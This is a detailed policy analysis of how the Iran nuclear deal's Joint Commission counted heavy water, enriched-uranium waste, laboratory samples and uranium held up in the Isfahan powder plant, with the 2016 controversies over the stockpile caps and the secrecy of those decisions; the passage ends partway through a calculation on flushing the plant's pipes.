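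The irradiation requirement made the finished fuel harder to misuse. Iran had to keep every fuel element emitting at least 1 rem per hour at a distance of one metre for 15 years. At that distance, a worker would reach the annual American limit for radiation workers, 5 rem, within five hours. That would complicate recovering the uranium, though a government in a hurry might accept the exposure. Albright and Stricker (2016), in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*, noted that Iran had irradiated many of the elements only lightly. The decision also barred Iran from building any component of a line for recovering uranium from plates or scrap, and that ban was probably the more useful protection.

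So the plates could leave Iran's stock and return to it without Iran ever having much of their uranium on hand at once. Iran gave up immediate possession but kept a supply of fuel. The scheme also penalized Iran for failing to finish a batch by holding up the next one.

### A limit worded as an estimate

Heavy water is water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. It is not radioactive. It slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium without an enrichment plant. Iran originally designed the Arak reactor to use heavy water and natural uranium.

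The deal's limit on heavy water was worded less firmly than its uranium cap. Ynet's *US, Iran clash over heavy water limits* explains that Iran was not to hold more than it needed, which the text of the deal estimated at 130 tonnes. The figure would drop to 90 tonnes once the rebuilt Arak reactor came into service. Iran was to make any excess "available for export to the international market" and deliver it to "the international buyer". Western governments treated 130 tonnes as a hard limit, but Iran did not.

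At the start of 2016, Iran had more than 130 tonnes of heavy water and no buyers for the surplus. Albright and Stricker (2016) write in *Heavy Water Loophole in the Iran Deal* that Iran did not want to stop production or dilute the excess. On 14 January, two days before Implementation Day, the Joint Commission (2016) approved a plan for Iran to move everything above 130 tonnes abroad, where it would stay, subject to IAEA verification, "in anticipation of the expeditious sale and delivery to international buyers".

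The decision is a single paragraph. It sets no deadline for Iran to sell the water and does not mention Oman, where the water went. The decision on fuel plates, three weeks earlier, was far more detailed.

### The overshoots of 2016

Iran's stock of heavy water went over the 130 tonne limit twice in 2016. The IAEA measured 130.9 tonnes on 17 February. Inspectors had already sealed 20 tonnes for export, and that water left on 24 February, so the first overshoot lasted about a week. The stock reached 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano raised this with Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, on 2 November, and on 8 November the IAEA measured 130.1 tonnes. Iran first promised to export 5 tonnes and then raised that to 11, which left on 19 November. The IAEA verified the 11 tonnes at their destination on 6 December.

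Those figures cover only the water in Iran. Albright and Stricker added the water that Iran had sent abroad but not yet sold, including an estimated 50 tonnes that left around Implementation Day.

| Date in 2016 | In Iran | In Iran and unsold abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 130.9 tonnes | 180.9 tonnes |
| 24 February | 110.9 tonnes | 180.9 tonnes |
| 9 May | 116.7 tonnes | 186.7 tonnes |
| 30 August | 126.5 tonnes | 164.5 tonnes |
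| 8 November | 130.1 tonnes | 130.1 to 168.1 tonnes |

(The range for November reflects uncertainty about whether Russia had taken the water it bought.)

Whether Iran exceeded its heavy water limit by a significant amount depends almost entirely on whether the water stored in Oman counts. An overshoot of 0.1 tonnes is trivial, but with the water in Oman included, Iran was nearly 57 tonnes over the limit in May.

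Iran appears to have slowed heavy water production sharply in the two weeks after 25 October, though it did not stop in time to avoid a second overshoot. It made an average of 75 kg a day between February and November, according to Albright and Stricker. At that rate it should have added about a tonne in those two weeks, but the stock rose by only a tenth of that. This weakens their claim that the overshoot was deliberate, which they based on Iran having passed 130 tonnes after a warning. Their figures do support a broader complaint that Iran had little reason to make less while it had somewhere to put the surplus. It was producing about 27 tonnes a year, against the 16 that the IAEA had given as the plant's capacity.

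### The American purchase

On 22 April 2016 the US Department of Energy agreed to buy 32 tonnes of heavy water for about $8.6 million from a subsidiary of Iran's atomic energy organisation. AP (2016) reported that the department planned to store it at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and resell it. The shipment had reached Oak Ridge by early September, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Iranian Heavy Water Arrives in U.S* (2016).

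Arms Control Today's *US Purchases Iranian Heavy Water* (2016) said that the purchase would help keep Iran within its limit, but it could do so only indirectly. The 32 tonnes were already in Oman, where, as The Iran Primer put it, they were stuck without a final destination. Buying them did not reduce the stock that the IAEA measured in Iran. The purchase provided the "expeditious sale" that the January decision had assumed and the market had not supplied. It also showed other customers that the water was usable. Moniz called it "perfectly good" after American tests, and his department hoped that other countries would buy next. A spokeswoman told Reuters (2016) that the United States would "not be Iran's customer forever."

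Critics objected that Washington was relieving Iran of its own obligation. Heinonen (2016), the former IAEA safeguards chief, argued that Iran had to export or dilute its excess, and that other countries had no duty to buy it if Iran could not find a customer. Albright and Stricker objected that Oak Ridge needed only six tonnes and had already chosen a Canadian supplier, but cancelled that order to take Iran's water instead. They also calculated that Iran had sold below both the market price and its own costs. According to them, Russia bought another 38 tonnes that it did not need.

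The critics were right that the purchase set a precedent. If the participants in an agreement buy whatever a country holds above its limit, that country can expect them to do so again, and in November Iran wrote to the IAEA's members offering more heavy water for sale. But the purchase was cheap, and it permanently removed 32 tonnes of heavy water from Iran's control. Iran could instead have diluted the excess with ordinary water, which Albright and Stricker describe as easy and safe. However, Iran could have vetoed any order to do so in the Joint Commission, and a dispute in January would have put Implementation Day at risk.

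### Whether stock abroad should count

In November 2016 the United States told the IAEA's board that "any excess heavy water cannot remain in Iran", in a statement that Iran Watch published. Announcing that the water was for sale did not satisfy the deal, because Iran also had to deliver it to a buyer. According to RFE/RL's *Iran Takes Stand On Nuclear Deal Provision That Clashes With U.S. View* (2017), Iran replied in a March 2017 letter that it did not have to ship out the excess if it could not immediately find buyers.

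Both readings have problems. Under Iran's, a country that could not sell its heavy water could stockpile it at home indefinitely, and the estimate of 130 tonnes would not limit anything. The American reading gives the number some force, but if delivery to a buyer is essential, the unsold water in Oman does not comply either, and Washington had approved that arrangement. American officials partly conceded this in December. *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Confirms Iran Shipped Sensitive Material Abroad* (Murphey, 2016) reports that they and their allies welcomed the 11 tonnes' arrival in Oman but stressed that a buyer still had to take them. Salehi said that there was a buyer, in a country he did not name. The January decision does not settle the matter, since it orders a transfer "prior to Implementation Day" and does not cover water that Iran made afterwards.

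Apart from the wording of the text, the best argument for counting the water in Oman is that Iran owned and controlled it, which is why Albright and Stricker thought it reasonable to add the two stocks together. If water stored abroad didn't count, a country could own more than the limit by keeping the excess elsewhere. The best argument against counting it is that the limits existed to slow any attempt to build a bomb, and water in Oman could not cool or moderate a reactor in Iran. Iran could have broken the January decision and brought the water back, but inspectors would have seen the stock at home rise, and Iran had no working reactor to put it in because it had filled the core of the old one at Arak with concrete. Building another would have taken years, so saving a few weeks on shipping would hardly have mattered.

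Leaving the heavy water in Oman out of the count did little harm, but the same rule would have been dangerous for uranium. A reviewer of *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* asked whether the precedent might spread to uranium. Suppose Iran had stored 1,240 kg of UF6 enriched to 3.67% across the Gulf and still owned it while waiting for a buyer. That is roughly enough for one bomb, and it fits in a single standard shipping cylinder. Bringing it back would have cut Iran's breakout time with 5,060 centrifuges from about 11 months to less than four, plus the time for the voyage. Paragraph 57 offered some protection because it required Iran to sell surplus uranium, whereas heavy water only had to be "made available". But the heavy water decision had shown how far the Joint Commission could stretch such wording.

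Neither ownership nor location is a good test on its own. Who can bring the material back, and how long that would take, matters more. By that standard, the LEU in Russia was rightly excluded from the count, since Iran had sold it and could not order its return. The fuel plates were also rightly excluded. Iran had a right to them, but they could come back only in small lots and under inspection. The heavy water in Oman had to stay abroad under the January decision, but it would have met the standard more easily with a deadline for selling it. Without a deadline, the question of what was left there remained open. In December 2019, after Washington had ended the sanctions waivers for such exports and the stock in Iran had risen to 131.5 tonnes, Stricker (2019) was still urging the IAEA to account for any heavy water left in Oman.

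## The January 2016 decision on waste, contamination and samples

The Joint Commission's decision of 6 January 2016 excluded several kinds of enriched uranium from the 300 kg count, including contaminated waste, residue in laboratories and equipment, and samples. The Commission kept the decision confidential, and the public first heard of it that September from David Albright's institute. In December the participants published the text along with seven other documents. The decision appears in French in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l’Agence* (2017).

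### The five paragraphs

According to the preamble, Iran told the Commission what it intended to do with certain materials, and the Commission approved these plans under its power to give guidance on implementation. Five paragraphs follow the preamble.

| Paragraph | Material left out of the count | Enrichment | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solid low-level waste, existing and future | Any LEU | No recovery plant for 15 years; storage under IAEA safeguards |
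| 2 | Liquid and sludge low-level waste, existing and future | Up to 3.67% | As for solid waste |
| 3 | Contamination in laboratories | Near 20% | Only at sites that the IAEA knew had handled such uranium |
| 4 | Residue in equipment that had made near-20% oxide | Up to 3.67% after flushing | Iran flushes the equipment with depleted uranium before Implementation Day |
| 5 | Laboratory standards, reference sources and safeguards samples | Up to 5%, and near 20% | No more than 6 kg enriched to 5% and 1 kg near 20% |

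Low-level waste is refuse that is only slightly radioactive. At an enrichment plant, it typically includes used gloves, wipes and filters, liquids from cleaning, and the sludge left after treating those liquids. The decision excludes solid waste enriched to below 20%, but liquids and sludge only up to 3.67%. It gives no reason for the difference, but the Commission may have been stricter about dissolved uranium because it is already a step closer to purification.

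For both kinds of waste, Iran may not build or operate any facility, or part of one, that could recover the LEU. Iran may turn liquids and sludge into solids for long-term storage, as long as the process does not separate out the uranium. The exclusion has no quantity limit and also covers equivalent waste that Iran would produce later. Albright described the LEU exemptions as permanent in The Jerusalem Post's *White House slams report of secret Iran deal exemptions*. The ban on recovery plants lasts 15 years, the same length as the cap.

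Near-20% uranium was more sensitive because the deal required Iran to make its near-20% oxide into reactor fuel, send it abroad or dilute it. In 2015 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that 125 kg of this uranium (uranium mass) was in scrap, waste and material still in process, and worried that the wording might let some of it stay in Iran. Paragraph 3 of the decision allowed some to stay as laboratory contamination, with no limit on the amount and, unlike the paragraphs on waste, no condition about recovery plants.

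Paragraph 4 covered the equipment that had converted near-20% UF6 into oxide. Some of the uranium had stuck inside, so Iran had to run depleted uranium through the equipment until the remainder was enriched to 3.67% or less. Diluting each kilogram of near-20% residue to 3.67% takes about 4.8 kg of depleted uranium, if the depleted uranium contains 0.3% uranium-235. Most of the mixture then flows out, and the Commission treated the rest as unrecoverable.

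The samples in paragraph 5 are different, because they are neither waste nor hard to use. Laboratories need uranium of known enrichment to calibrate their instruments, and inspectors need samples to check Iran's declarations. Since this uranium may be quite pure, only its small quantity makes it harmless. Six kilograms at 5% and one kilogram near 20% contain about half a kilogram of uranium-235 between them, a fiftieth of the IAEA's significant quantity. Had these seven kilograms counted, they would have used up about 3.5% of the cap. (The grammar of the French version ties the two limits to calibration devices in particular, but they make more sense as limits on the whole group.)

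### What "unrecoverable" means

Apart from the samples, the decision exempts each material because the Commission considered it unrecoverable. Yet it sets no test for this, such as a maximum concentration of uranium or a cost or time beyond which recovery becomes impractical, and it does not name anyone to judge. The French version puts the phrase about waste between commas, which suggests that all low-level waste is unrecoverable by definition.

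The term comes from ordinary nuclear accounting. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a country can take stored material off its books as "retained waste" if it is "deemed to be unrecoverable for the time being". That works well enough for a commercial plant, whose operator has no reason to spend more on extracting uranium than the uranium is worth.

Albright had already argued about fuel that a government racing to build a bomb might pay far more. In their September report, Albright and Stricker applied the argument to waste and added that separating LEU from the other chemicals in such products is typically straightforward.

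Iran knew how to recover uranium from scrap. In August 2015 it had 138.9 kg of near-20% uranium in scrap, waste and material in process, left over from making oxide and fuel. By November it had fed 95.9 kg of this into a recovery process, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taking Stock of Iran’s Near 20 Percent LEU*. Uranium listed as waste may therefore still be recoverable. But much of that material was valuable scrap from a fuel production line, and a drum of contaminated gloves would yield far less uranium for the same work.

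The ban on recovery plants partly makes up for the missing test, since no one can recover uranium from sludge without the equipment. But in December Albright told Lifhits (2016, *U.N. Agency Publishes Secret Iran Deal Docs On Exemptions Obama Admin Dismissed*) that Iran would probably build such a plant only in secret and only if it meant to break out, so a promise not to build one was a poor reason to call the material unrecoverable.

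He was right about the word, and "not quickly recoverable" would have been more accurate. But Iran's promise not to build a recovery plant was still useful. Without it, Iran could have built one openly for a respectable purpose, such as cleaning up waste, and had it ready on the day it decided to break out. The promise made building the plant a violation in itself, and if Iran chose to break the promise, construction would still take time.

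### "Usable" uranium

When Albright and Stricker published their report on 1 September 2016, they knew the broad categories of waste and contamination but not the amounts. A senior official told them that the waste would have put Iran over 300 kg if it had counted, and that without the Commission's decisions some of Iran's nuclear facilities would not have complied with the deal by Implementation Day. The report also covered the heavy water in Oman and some oversized hot cells (shielded chambers for handling radioactive material).

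The White House rejected the report the same day. An official told The Jerusalem Post that Iran had "never" been over its limit and accused critics of spreading "misinformation and distortions".

Reporters then questioned spokesman John Kirby at a State Department (2016) briefing. Asked whether LEU still in the system counted toward the stockpile, Kirby replied that Iran could have no more than 300 kg of LEU "usable" for making fissile material. A reporter read the limit aloud from the main text of the deal and pointed out that it did not contain that word. Another asked who had determined which forms were usable, since the deal had no such list. Kirby said he was not a nuclear expert. When reporters asked whether Iran had stayed under 300 kg "in any form", including the three kinds of waste in the report, he only repeated that Iran had not exceeded its limit.

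Much of the briefing concerned the word "exemptions". Kirby said several times that the Commission had granted no "exceptions" that would let Iran keep excess material it could use in a breakout. He would not say whether it had granted "exemptions", and preferred to call its decisions "guidance". This was awkward because, according to *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*, government officials had told Albright and Stricker to write "exemptions" and not "exceptions" before they published the exemptions paper.

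Kirby's answer fairly summarized most of a decision that he could not discuss. He also told reporters that he was not privy to the Commission's work. The two sides were using different counting rules, only one of which was public. If low-level waste is outside the stockpile, "never over 300 kg" can be true, and the official who said that Iran would otherwise have been over the cap can also be right.

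But "usable" is a worse test than "unrecoverable". It doesn't fit the laboratory samples, which the Commission excluded even though they are usable. More seriously, it doesn't specify how much processing material can need and still count as usable. Oxide powder cannot go into a centrifuge as it is, so on a narrow reading it would not count, and the cap would limit only gas, as Kuperman had feared in 2015. One reporter came close to this point by reminding Kirby that Iran could convert LEU into other forms and back. Kirby at one point gave a better definition, "material that it could enrich further if it were not for the JCPOA", but that still doesn't specify what Iran would have to do to the material first.

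### The effect on breakout time

The published decision gives no quantity for the waste. The best public estimate came from a former IAEA safeguards official with direct experience of Iran's LEU waste, whom Albright and Stricker quoted a week after their report. He thought the waste could contain more than 100 kg of LEU, perhaps considerably more, mainly in sludge and in the chemical traps at the enrichment plants. Albright and Stricker put this at roughly 1% of all the LEU Iran had ever made, which was about 16,000 kg of UF6. One per cent would be 160 kg of UF6, or 108 kg of uranium. They called the analysis preliminary.

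AP gave a similar figure in *Iran, 6 powers make public restricted nuke deal documents*, carried by Fox News. It reported that Iran had more than 100 kg of liquid or solid waste "containing" LEU when the deal was agreed. This may be the weight of the waste, in which case the uranium in it could weigh much less.

Defenders of the decision thought the waste did not matter for breakout. The Wisconsin Project's *The Real Problem with Iran’s Nuclear Exemptions is Secrecy* argued that LEU in waste cannot go through a centrifuge, so it has minimal effect unless Iran recovers it, and Iran would have to report any recovery to the IAEA. Third Way's *JCPOA* also found no sign of a shorter breakout time.

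The formulas behind the earlier table of breakout times give a rough upper limit on how much the waste could have mattered. If it held 160 kg of LEU (UF6 mass) at 3.67% and Iran could extract all of it, a breakout of about 11 months with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges would be a little over five weeks shorter.

Slow recovery would not necessarily spoil the plan. The centrifuges would use up the permitted 300 kg in about a month and then spend ten months enriching natural uranium. LEU that emerged from the waste in the third or fourth month would still save them work. The reporting requirement would not help much either, because a country that is breaking out has already accepted that inspectors will notice. (It would help against a slow, secret diversion, which is a different danger.)

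Five weeks is still too high for any realistic attempt with that amount of waste. Iran would have to build a plant, collect the waste and accept losses at every step, and some of the uranium was probably below 3.67%. If the former inspector was right that there was "considerably more" waste, the figure would rise again, but the same obstacles would apply.

The American estimate of a one-year breakout was based on Iran having 300 kg of LEU ready to enrich, and leaving the waste out kept that assumption roughly correct. If all the waste had counted, the cap would have been tighter than the estimate required. With 160 kg in waste, Iran could have kept only 140 kg of clean UF6, and breakout would have taken about five weeks longer. The Commission therefore gave up a margin that a literal reading of the text would have provided, but did not shorten the breakout time that Washington had promised.

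This also qualifies the claim that Iran would have missed Implementation Day. Iran had just sent 11 tonnes of LEU materials to Russia and was diluting more. It could probably have disposed of another 100 or 200 kg of clean UF6 to make room for the waste, although this might have delayed the lifting of sanctions. The near-20% contamination was a harder problem because keeping less LEU elsewhere would not have offset it. On a strict reading, Iran would have had to remove every trace of it from its laboratories.

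The waste would matter more with time. Albright expected Natanz to produce 100 kg of LEU a month (UF6 mass). At that rate, Iran would make 18,000 kg over 15 years, and if 1% again ended up as waste, the exempt stock would grow by 180 kg to about 340 kg, more than the 300 kg cap. Few operators would waste enriched uranium on purpose, but a limit on the exempt amount would have removed the concern with little downside.

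### Interpretation or amendment

Kirby insisted that the Commission could give guidance on the agreement but could not change it. A reporter compared the Commission to a judge, who cannot rewrite a law but can greatly affect how it operates.

The deal limited hot cells to six cubic metres but explicitly let the Commission approve larger ones, and Kirby could read the relevant sentence aloud. The Wisconsin Project listed other restrictions that the text lets the Commission relax, such as those on uranium-metal fuel research and the mechanical testing of new centrifuges, but waste is not among them. For the decision of 6 January, the Commission relied on its general power to advise on "other implementation matters".

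In *The Latest Attack on the Nuclear Deal Is Untrue (As Usual)*, Larison quoted comments that Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association made to Foreign Policy. Davenport said it was "a bridge too far" to call the decision a secret exemption that Iran needed to reach Implementation Day. She thought such decisions were the Commission's job, since it existed partly to distinguish attempts at evasion from technical problems.

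There is a good case that leaving out the waste was interpretation. The deal did not define "stockpile", and contaminated gloves are not what most people would call one. The fuel rules offered a precedent, and the IAEA's own accounting treats stored waste in a similar way. Everyone with a right to object had agreed, too. The preamble calls the decision a common understanding of the scope of the commitments. That resembles a rule in the law of treaties, under which later agreement between the parties is a guide to what a treaty means. (The deal was a political commitment and not a treaty, but the principle is a sensible one.)

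The opposing argument is that paragraphs 56 and 59, read literally, count everything except certain fuel. The conditions also suggest that waste counted, because Iran would not have needed to promise anything in return for leaving it out if it had never been part of the stockpile.

That last argument is weaker than it looks when applied to the waste, because the promise not to build a recovery plant helps make the waste unrecoverable and so is part of the test. It works better against the limits on samples, because the numbers six and one can't be derived from any reading of paragraph 56. They are new terms, which makes paragraph 5 a small amendment that everyone accepted. The same is probably true of the near-20% contamination, because the deal had firmly required Iran to get rid of that material. Third Way, which supported the deal, came close to conceding this when it described the exemptions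 as "narrow, technical deviations from the language of the deal".

Whether the decision was an amendment matters mainly because of the exemptions that might follow. Albright and Stricker argued that even a small exemption would make it harder to refuse Iran the next one. By then Iran was already asking for another, for uranium in the pipes of its powder plant. The risk was real because the Commission had not explained why the waste was unrecoverable. If it had published a standard, such as a maximum concentration, it could have used that standard to refuse later requests. Without one, the precedent was that leftover uranium could be excluded from the count if everybody agreed.

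### Whether the secrecy was justified

*Phony Alarms about the Iran Nuclear Deal* (The National Interest, 2016) rejected accusations of a cover-up because the deal's confidentiality clause entitled the participants to keep the decision private. Richard Nephew, the former negotiator, told Foreign Policy that nobody had alleged that the administration failed to brief Congress, and that he found it hard to see anything "nefarious" in what had happened.

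It is less clear how well the administration had briefed Congress. Reuters' *US, others agreed secret exemptions for Iran* (2016) reported, citing Albright, that confidential documents went to Capitol Hill on 16 January, after the Commission had granted the exemptions. Robert Menendez, a Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee who opposed the deal, told Reuters that he had not been aware of the exemptions or received any briefing. Congressional sources told the Wisconsin Project that members of the Senate Intelligence Committee had not been briefed either. These accounts are compatible if the documents arrived but few people read them, in which case sending them did little to help Congress oversee the deal.

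The confidentiality clause also explains only why the Commission could keep the decision secret. When reporters asked Kirby why it should, he answered that diplomatic discussions generally stay confidential unless all the parties agree to disclose them. That is a good reason to protect what each government said, since negotiators will make fewer concessions if they expect them to become public, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the resulting rule. Albright and Stricker reported that some experts feared Iran would abandon the deal if such matters became public, an argument the two found curious.

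There is an especially strong case for making a counting rule public, because nobody can interpret the count without it. After Implementation Day, the IAEA stopped publishing a precise inventory of Iran's LEU. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Veil* notes that the agency's February 2016 report, its first since that day, was seven pages long, while earlier ones had routinely run to more than 20. Outsiders learned only that the stock was no more than 300 kg, and until September they did not know that the count left out some of the uranium.

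Secrecy also did not help the deal's supporters. In *More Information Is Needed to Evaluate Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, Bauer and Clawson (2017) acknowledged that the concessions could be called minor and justifiable, but thought that putting them in undisclosed documents made them look suspicious. The decision on waste would have been easy to defend in January 2016 because it banned recovery plants and kept the waste in storage under safeguards. By September, Kirby had to defend the decision without being able to mention either condition.

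### The publication of December 2016

The IAEA posted the eight documents on its website on 23 December 2016. Helga Schmid, a senior EU official, had sent them two days earlier on behalf of Federica Mogherini, who coordinated the Commission. Schmid noted in her letter that all the participants had approved the documents, and described them as "merely providing clarifications", in the English version quoted by VOA's *IAEA Publishes Restricted Documents on Iran Nuclear Activities*.

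The letter did not explain the timing. Iran's foreign ministry put seven of the documents on its website the same day, to forestall what IRNA's *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016) called baseless reports in the Western media. AP reported that Iran and the six powers wanted to show that Tehran was not evading its limits. Albright's *Assessing the Iran Deal* (2017) commended the release and credited pressure from Congress, from groups like his own and from the election of Donald Trump, who was due to take office in January. Lifhits had reported that the incoming administration intended to publish the documents and that leading Democratic senators favoured doing so. Since publication was likely anyway, the participants had good reason to release the documents themselves, with their own description.

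Besides the decision on waste, the set included decisions on fuel plates, heavy water and hot cells, two technical papers on centrifuges, and the procedures for approving Iran's nuclear imports. The last of the eight documents also exempts LEU of up to 3.67%, in any form, from the cap once Iran has irradiated it in the Tehran Research Reactor, provided that it meets the same radiation requirement as the reactor's own fuel. The French text dates this decision 18 December 2016, although Bauer and Clawson write that all eight documents predate Implementation Day. This exemption has no quantity limit either, but its test is clearer than "unrecoverable" because inspectors can measure a dose rate.

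The documents largely confirmed what Albright and Stricker had reported. The Commission had left LEU in solid, liquid and sludge waste out of the count, along with near-20% laboratory contamination, so the limit did not apply to every kilogram of LEU in Iran. The decision on hot cells lists them in groups of two, three, six and eight, which add up to the 19 that Albright and Stricker reported. Kirby's defence was stronger than it had seemed in September, because the Commission had tied most of the exclusions to whether Iran could recover the uranium.

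The publication left out how much uranium was in the waste or the laboratories, and the technical grounds for calling it unrecoverable. According to Bauer and Clawson, informed observers knew of many other decisions that the Joint Commission had not released. Bauer and Clawson suggested that Washington, which could block any decision, should refuse to approve new ones until the Commission became more open. On 10 January 2017, the day they published that advice, the Commission again used the phrase "deemed unrecoverable", for the uranium in the powder plant. This time it specified a procedure that Iran had to complete and the IAEA had to verify before the label applied.

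## Uranium left in the pipes of the powder plant

The Enriched UO2 Powder Plant (EUPP) at Isfahan turned enriched UF6 into uranium dioxide, the powder that fuel makers press into reactor pellets. Iran was still building it in early 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Iran Is Complying with First Phase of Nuclear Deal*. The plant took in about 2,900 kg of uranium and then stood idle under the deal, with some of that uranium still in its pipes and tanks.

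Hold-up of this kind is normal. A plant that makes oxide by a wet process first reacts UF6 with water to make a uranyl fluoride solution. It then turns the dissolved uranium into a solid, filters and dries it, and heats it in hydrogen to produce the powder. Sludge coats the tanks, powder collects in pipe bends and filters, and faulty batches go to a separate scrap system for reprocessing.

Iran spent the last months of 2015 emptying the plant. In May 2016 Albright estimated that 100 to 200 kg of uranium had remained there on Implementation Day, probably closer to 100, and that this was perhaps almost all the LEU left in the country. Later figures support that estimate. Iran recovered 35.7 kg in April 2016, and the IAEA eventually accepted a figure of 99.9 kg for the rest. The total, about 136 kg, was less than 5% of what had gone into the plant but two-thirds of the 202.8 kg of uranium the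 cap allowed.

The Joint Commission's decision of 6 January 2016 exempted waste and the residue in equipment that had made near-20% oxide. It did not mention the LEU left in the powder plant, so that LEU counted toward the cap, as Albright and Stricker reported in September. The IAEA had left some doubt about this in February, when it noted only that the stock included 20 to 40 kg that Iran considered recoverable from the plant. But a year later the agency cited a new decision as its reason for excluding the LEU in the plant, and it would hardly have needed that decision if it had never counted the material.

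### What 100 kg does to the allowance

Most press reports put the hold-up at 100 kg without specifying whether they meant uranium or UF6, a difference that matters under a cap this small. The table shows how much clean UF6 Iran could have held alongside various amounts of hold-up, and how long Natanz would have taken to make it at the 100 kg of UF6 a month that Albright expected.

| Hold-up in the plant | Room left, as uranium | Room left, as UF6 | Time for Natanz to fill it |
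|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent of 100 kg of UF6 | 135.2 kg | 200 kg | 2 months |
| 100 kg of uranium | 102.8 kg | 152 kg | about 6½ weeks |
| 136 kg of uranium | 67 kg | 99 kg | 1 month |
| 200 kg of uranium | 2.8 kg | 4 kg | just over a day |

The Wall Street Journal seems to have mixed up its units. Norman (2016) reported there that Iran had an estimated 100 kg of enriched uranium stuck in the plant, and compared this with the cap of 300 kg. According to Tasnim's *Diplomat*, the newspaper expected in January 2017 that a clean-out would bring the stock below 200 kg, a figure it seems to have reached by subtracting 100 kg from 300 kg. But the 100 kg was uranium and the 300 kg was UF6, so the subtraction should have given about 152 kg of UF6.

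The third row is the best estimate for Implementation Day, and it helps explain why Natanz made so little LEU in 2016. At full production, Iran would have reached the cap within about a month.

### The dispute during 2016

Albright heard in the spring of 2016 that Iran might ask for an exemption, and in his May report he urged Washington to refuse. He argued that the deal's exceptions for fuel applied to fuel Iran might make in the future, while this uranium was left over from before the deal took effect. American officials had told his institute in the summer of 2015 that they fully expected Iran to empty the plant. He wanted Iran to collect whatever remained and ship it out.

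Albright was right about the text, but less convincing when he argued that Iran must value the uranium because it had not exported it. Iran may have cared more about the plant than the uranium, since scraping out the last residue might have meant taking the equipment apart. Norman's sources later stressed that Iran could clean the plant without dismantling it.

In July Vladimir Voronkov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, told the news agency TASS that enriched uranium had accumulated in pipes and other devices. He added that what had been discovered "exceeds the allowed limit of 300 kilograms", the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune reported. If he meant only the uranium in the pipes, they would have had to hold more than 202.8 kg, twice what the IAEA later accepted. He more likely meant Iran's whole stock, including the pipes, or was relying on an early estimate that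 was too high.

Iran sent the IAEA a new report on the hold-up on 27 July, after recovering the 35.7 kg. The IAEA concluded that Iran had overestimated the quantity and asked for a revision on 23 August. Iran had no obvious reason to exaggerate an amount that used up its allowance, unless it expected an exemption. Inspectors still care about overestimates, because uranium that a country lists as stuck in a pipe could be somewhere else. Nothing suggests that this happened at Isfahan.

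Also in July, the Joint Commission set up the Technical Working Group that the deal had planned for judging Iranian-made fuel. According to Albright and Stricker, the group was apparently going to consider the hold-up as well.

The four quarterly reports of 2016 did not include inventories, so they did not show how close Iran was to the cap. In November, the IAEA and Iran were still discussing how much uranium was left in the plant's pipes.

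The IAEA first published a total in February 2017, counting 101.7 kg of uranium and listing the 99.9 kg in the powder plant separately. *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* (Albright and Stricker, 2017) adds the two to get 201.6 kg. That is 1.2 kg below the cap, or about half a day's output from Natanz at full production. The total at the end of 2016 was probably a few kilograms lower, because Iran had been slowly adding to its stock of UF6.

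The margin was so small that nobody can be sure Iran stayed under the cap throughout 2016. Inspectors usually estimate hold-up from outside, by measuring the gamma rays that pass through the pipe walls, and these estimates can easily be off by 10%. An error of little more than 1% in the 99.9 kg would have put Iran over. Albright and Stricker had also heard from two independent sources that the total exceeded the cap, and they suspected that Iran's downward revision explained the difference. The IAEA had its own assessment of the hold-up, so it wasn't relying on Iran's word. But it had been confirming for more than a year that the stock was within the limit before it received an Iranian estimate it agreed with, on 19 February 2017. An excess of a few kilograms stuck in pipes would have been a violation, though it would have made no practical difference to breakout time.

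Donald Trump's election in November made a solution more urgent. Norman reported that Washington and its allies were pressing Iran to clean out the plant so that the stock would fall well below the cap and not cause a crisis early in the new administration. The talks had begun months earlier. One Western official said the aim was to make material that was "already incredibly difficult to recover unrecoverable". Iran's foreign ministry called the report "completely false" and denied any new talks on changing the deal, according to the Financial Tribune's *Qasemi Denies Report on Fresh Nuclear Talks*. Less than two months later, Iran agreed to the clean-out. The denial was technically defensible because the participants described the agreement as an understanding of the existing terms.

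### The decision of 10 January 2017

The Joint Commission approved Iran's plan on the following conditions.

1. Iran feeds depleted uranium through two parts of the plant: the equipment that turns uranyl fluoride solution into uranium dioxide, and the scrap processing system.
2. It continues until the IAEA verifies that the material coming out of each part is at the level of natural uranium or below.
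3. Iran downblends any enriched uranium in that output to the same level.
4. While this is going on, neither the estimated hold-up nor the output counts toward the cap. This lasts for no more than 120 days from the start.
5. Whatever LEU stays in the equipment afterwards is "deemed unrecoverable" and permanently out of the count, provided that Iran builds and operates no facility able to recover it for 15 years from Implementation Day.

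If Iran puts enriched uranium through the plant again, it may use the same process to exempt whatever uranium is left in the pipes. Under the decision, experts were also to "engage with Iran's concerns" about how the stockpile was defined, so Iran evidently wanted more than this exemption.

The decision doesn't cover the front of the plant, where UF6 becomes uranyl fluoride. Uranyl fluoride dissolves readily in water, so little residue probably remained there. Uranium left in the equipment at other plants (hold-up) also continued to count, and the IAEA's February inventory included 1.2 kg of it.

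This decision followed the deal's text much more closely than the one on waste. Paragraph 57 required Iran to downblend its surplus to natural level or sell it, and flushing the pipes with depleted uranium downblends the surplus in place. The main departures were the 120-day grace period and the exemption for any uranium the flush did not dilute. The deadline also gave Iran a reason to finish, which the heavy water decision of January 2016 had not done. The decision's text was public almost at once. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016) notes that an addendum appeared on 12 January, two days after the meeting.

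### Whether flushing really dilutes the residue

Suppose the equipment contains 100 kg of uranium at 3.67%, Iran pumps in depleted uranium at 0.3%, and everything mixes perfectly while an equal amount flows out. After F kilograms have gone through, the enrichment of the mixture, in per cent, is

0.3 + 3.37 × e^(−F/100)

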